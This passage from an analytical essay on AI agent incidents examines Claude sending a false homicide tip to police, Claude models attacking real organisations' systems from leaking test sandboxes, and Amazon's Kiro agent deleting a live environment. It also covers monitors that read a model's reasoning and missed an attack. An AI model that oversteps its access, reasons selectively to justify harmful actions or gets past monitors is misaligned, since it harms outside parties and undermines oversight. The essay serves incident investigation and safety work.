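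Anthropic's other changes extend beyond the model. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline, discontinued others, and updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. It is also extending its safety training from coding to web search and computer use. Cutting off internet access works regardless of why Claude sent the tip, just as keeping robotaxis off the road during school hours would have worked regardless of why they passed buses. The updated tools blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tried them, but this is a weak test because the company already knew the cases.

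### Ten weeks without an alarm

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called this delay "unacceptable". A better model might never have sent the tip, but no flaw in the model can explain the delay, because somebody at Anthropic had to notice the tip once it was sent.

Detection took up almost 90% of the delay. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic stopped the automated testing process when it discovered the tip, so the process stayed in place for ten weeks after it went wrong. Anthropic's July report on earlier incidents says that the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, five days after the tip. That review concerned cybersecurity tests, however, and a false witness statement was a different kind of hazard.

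The police had the tip in their records throughout but did not know that an AI model had written it, and they have not explained why it went to spam. The only defence that worked therefore belonged to an organisation that did not know it was part of a test, and nobody has shown that it would work again. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but if the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work on a murder case before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

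### From a leaking sandbox to a reckless model

Anthropic's explanation of its earlier incidents changed within six weeks. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

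In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and shifted much of the explanation to the models' behavior. It identified "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited its first analysis and contributed to its first explanation.

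The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* drew the opposite lesson from the September assessment, concluding that the environment had misled the models. Both explanations identify a real cause. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A more cautious model could also have prevented them by stopping when it saw signs that its targets were real.

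Neither the sandbox leak nor the models' recklessness alone explains why these particular runs did harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, reports other sandbox misconfigurations that models used without compromising any outside system, so a leak was not sufficient. The models presumably had the same tendencies on runs where the sandbox held, so recklessness was not sufficient either. The harm required both, along with instructions that did not specify which systems the exercise covered. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

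Monitoring could have failed for the same reason as the model. Anthropic later tried several monitors on the transcripts. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident, which involved the more capable Claude Mythos 5, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An engineer who counted the model and this kind of monitor as two independent defences would have overestimated the protection, just as the robot company would if damp could disable both its wheel sensor and its lamp.

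### A deleted environment at Amazon

Amazon attributed an outage in December 2025 to user misconfiguration. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, based on accounts from employees, that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment. According to the report, the outage lasted 13 hours. It affected a tool that customers in one region use to track their spending.

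Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error. An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Critics, including some employees, blamed the decision to let an agent act without supervision.

The permissions made the deletion possible, but Kiro chose to carry it out. Amazon's comparison with other tools would be convincing if engineers with equally broad permissions deleted live environments about as often as the agent did. Without those figures, the comparison shows only that the permissions were dangerous for anyone to have. Amazon also sells Kiro, so blaming the engineer protected its product, much as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone would predict. The critics' account is also incomplete, because an agent without permission to delete anything could only have suggested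 the deletion.

Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review before anyone could get access to live systems. This checks engineers and agents alike, so it fits neither side's explanation very well. Woods expects AI agents to misbehave as people give them more authority, with larger consequences as the agents become more capable. If he is right, a check on authority will be useful even after Amazon has improved the agent and trained the engineer.

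### The records an investigator needs

Outsiders could not settle the dispute over Kiro without its instructions, its permissions and a log of its actions. Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing systems for reporting AI incidents depend largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history.

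Their framework divides the causes of an incident into three kinds. System-related factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page the agent reads. Cognitive factors come from how the agent handled the task, for example if it misunderstood a request. For the false tip, an investigator could ask whether training had rewarded completing forms regardless of the consequences, what was in the instructions and on the police page, and whether Claude understood that the form was live.

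To answer such questions, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. They recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents keep these records and provide them on request. Access to the system matters most for the cognitive factors. In July, Anthropic drew the wrong conclusion from Claude's written reasoning. It revised that conclusion only after further work, which included rerunning the models with altered evidence and examining their internal activity.

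However, an investigator could not explain the ten-week delay from a log of the agent's actions alone. They would also need to know what alerts Anthropic's monitoring produced, who was supposed to read them, and what other work those people had that summer.

### Lessons from older disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, look at the organisations that build and use AI. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells two classes of things apart. The title adapts Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on drivers. The paper draws six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters:

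1. **Poor risk perception.** Organisations overlook hazards because of bad assumptions. One healthcare model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less money had been spent, although its developers were explicitly concerned about bias.
2. **Incentives.** Growth and profit override safety work, as at Boeing.
3. **Permanent rush.** The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and later lost it.
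4. **No bad news.** When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank revealed a vulnerability to rising interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.
5. **Safe components do not make a safe system.** The paper's main example is Chernobyl, which it does not trace to any single component failure.
6. **Kicking the can.** Designers leave difficult decisions to operators or users, who then take the blame.

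According to Kroll and colleagues, companies make the fifth mistake with AI when they treat a model's benchmark scores as proof of safety, or leave safety to filters and monitoring models. They also argue that calling a large model one component hides the many inputs and human decisions that went into it. The monitor accepted Claude's reasoning, which supports their concern about filters. The sixth lesson applies to Amazon if the company expected its engineers to catch any mistakes the agent made.

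The lessons are more useful as questions for an investigator than as findings, because Kroll and colleagues chose disasters that illustrate each lesson and did not compare them with equally rushed organisations that had no disaster. Chernobyl is also a doubtful example of the fifth lesson, since Perrow, whose theory they use, blamed it on avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues accept that reliable models are necessary but object to treating reliability as sufficient, which leaves open how much of the danger a better model could remove.

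### When the model is the right explanation

A flaw in a valve matters only where that valve is installed, and only for the one job it does, whereas a model like Claude does many jobs for many operators. If the model tends to carry on when it should stop, it could send a false tip to the police at one site and delete files at another. Investigators who examined each site separately would find a vague instruction at one and an overly broad permission at the other, and would miss the tendency behind both accidents. Retraining the model could then be the right repair, and it would help even operators who never investigate anything.

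This is a good objection, and investigators can collect evidence to test it. If the model-level explanation is right, the behaviour should persist with different tools, instructions and operators, but change when another model replaces the original in the same surroundings.

The four cybersecurity incidents cannot settle this by themselves because, although they involved four different Claude models, they all happened in tests built by one partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. The October cases are stronger evidence of a shared tendency because they involved several models, different websites and tools, and both testing and everyday internal use. But Anthropic ran all of them and found them by searching for bad behaviour. Estimating a rate would require counting how often the models met an obstacle and stopped, which is the same base-rate problem as with worn sensors. Cases from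 customers with their own tools and instructions would be a better test.

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. All three models had the same surroundings, so the difference in rates came from the models.

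The company also changed the evidence while keeping the model the same. When the transcript made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model-level explanation is therefore strong for Mythos 5, while unclear instructions explain more of Opus 4.7's behaviour. A single good outcome can be luck, since a third model that had stopped by itself during the real incident continued in most of the reruns.

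Retraining the model is not always the most effective repair, even when the model largely explains an accident. Suppose one test environment in 1,000 leaks. In 10,000 tests, ten will leak, and a model that does harm in 80% of leaks will cause eight incidents. Replacing it with a model that does harm in 30% of leaks reduces the number of incidents to three, while keeping the old model but making leaks ten times rarer reduces it to fewer than one. However, the better model is also more cautious when a customer runs it in an environment that nobody at Anthropic has checked.

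Retraining also requires some idea of what went wrong in training. Anthropic tried to identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning but could not. The behaviour did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic examined, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. In a separate test, adding more training environments aimed at safe behaviour reduced the biased reasoning, so the company may have found a repair that works without knowing what caused the flaw.

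However, tests may not predict how a model behaves in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six behaved better in real use than in comparable tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and false descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

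A model's rate of misbehaviour therefore depends partly on how it interprets its surroundings, so the rate measured in one test does not describe the model alone. Comparisons between models are more reliable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in tests also tended to do better in real use. So an investigator who suspects the model should run several models through the same reconstruction of the accident, then repeat the comparison with different instructions and tools. If one model consistently does worse than the others, retraining it is a sensible repair.
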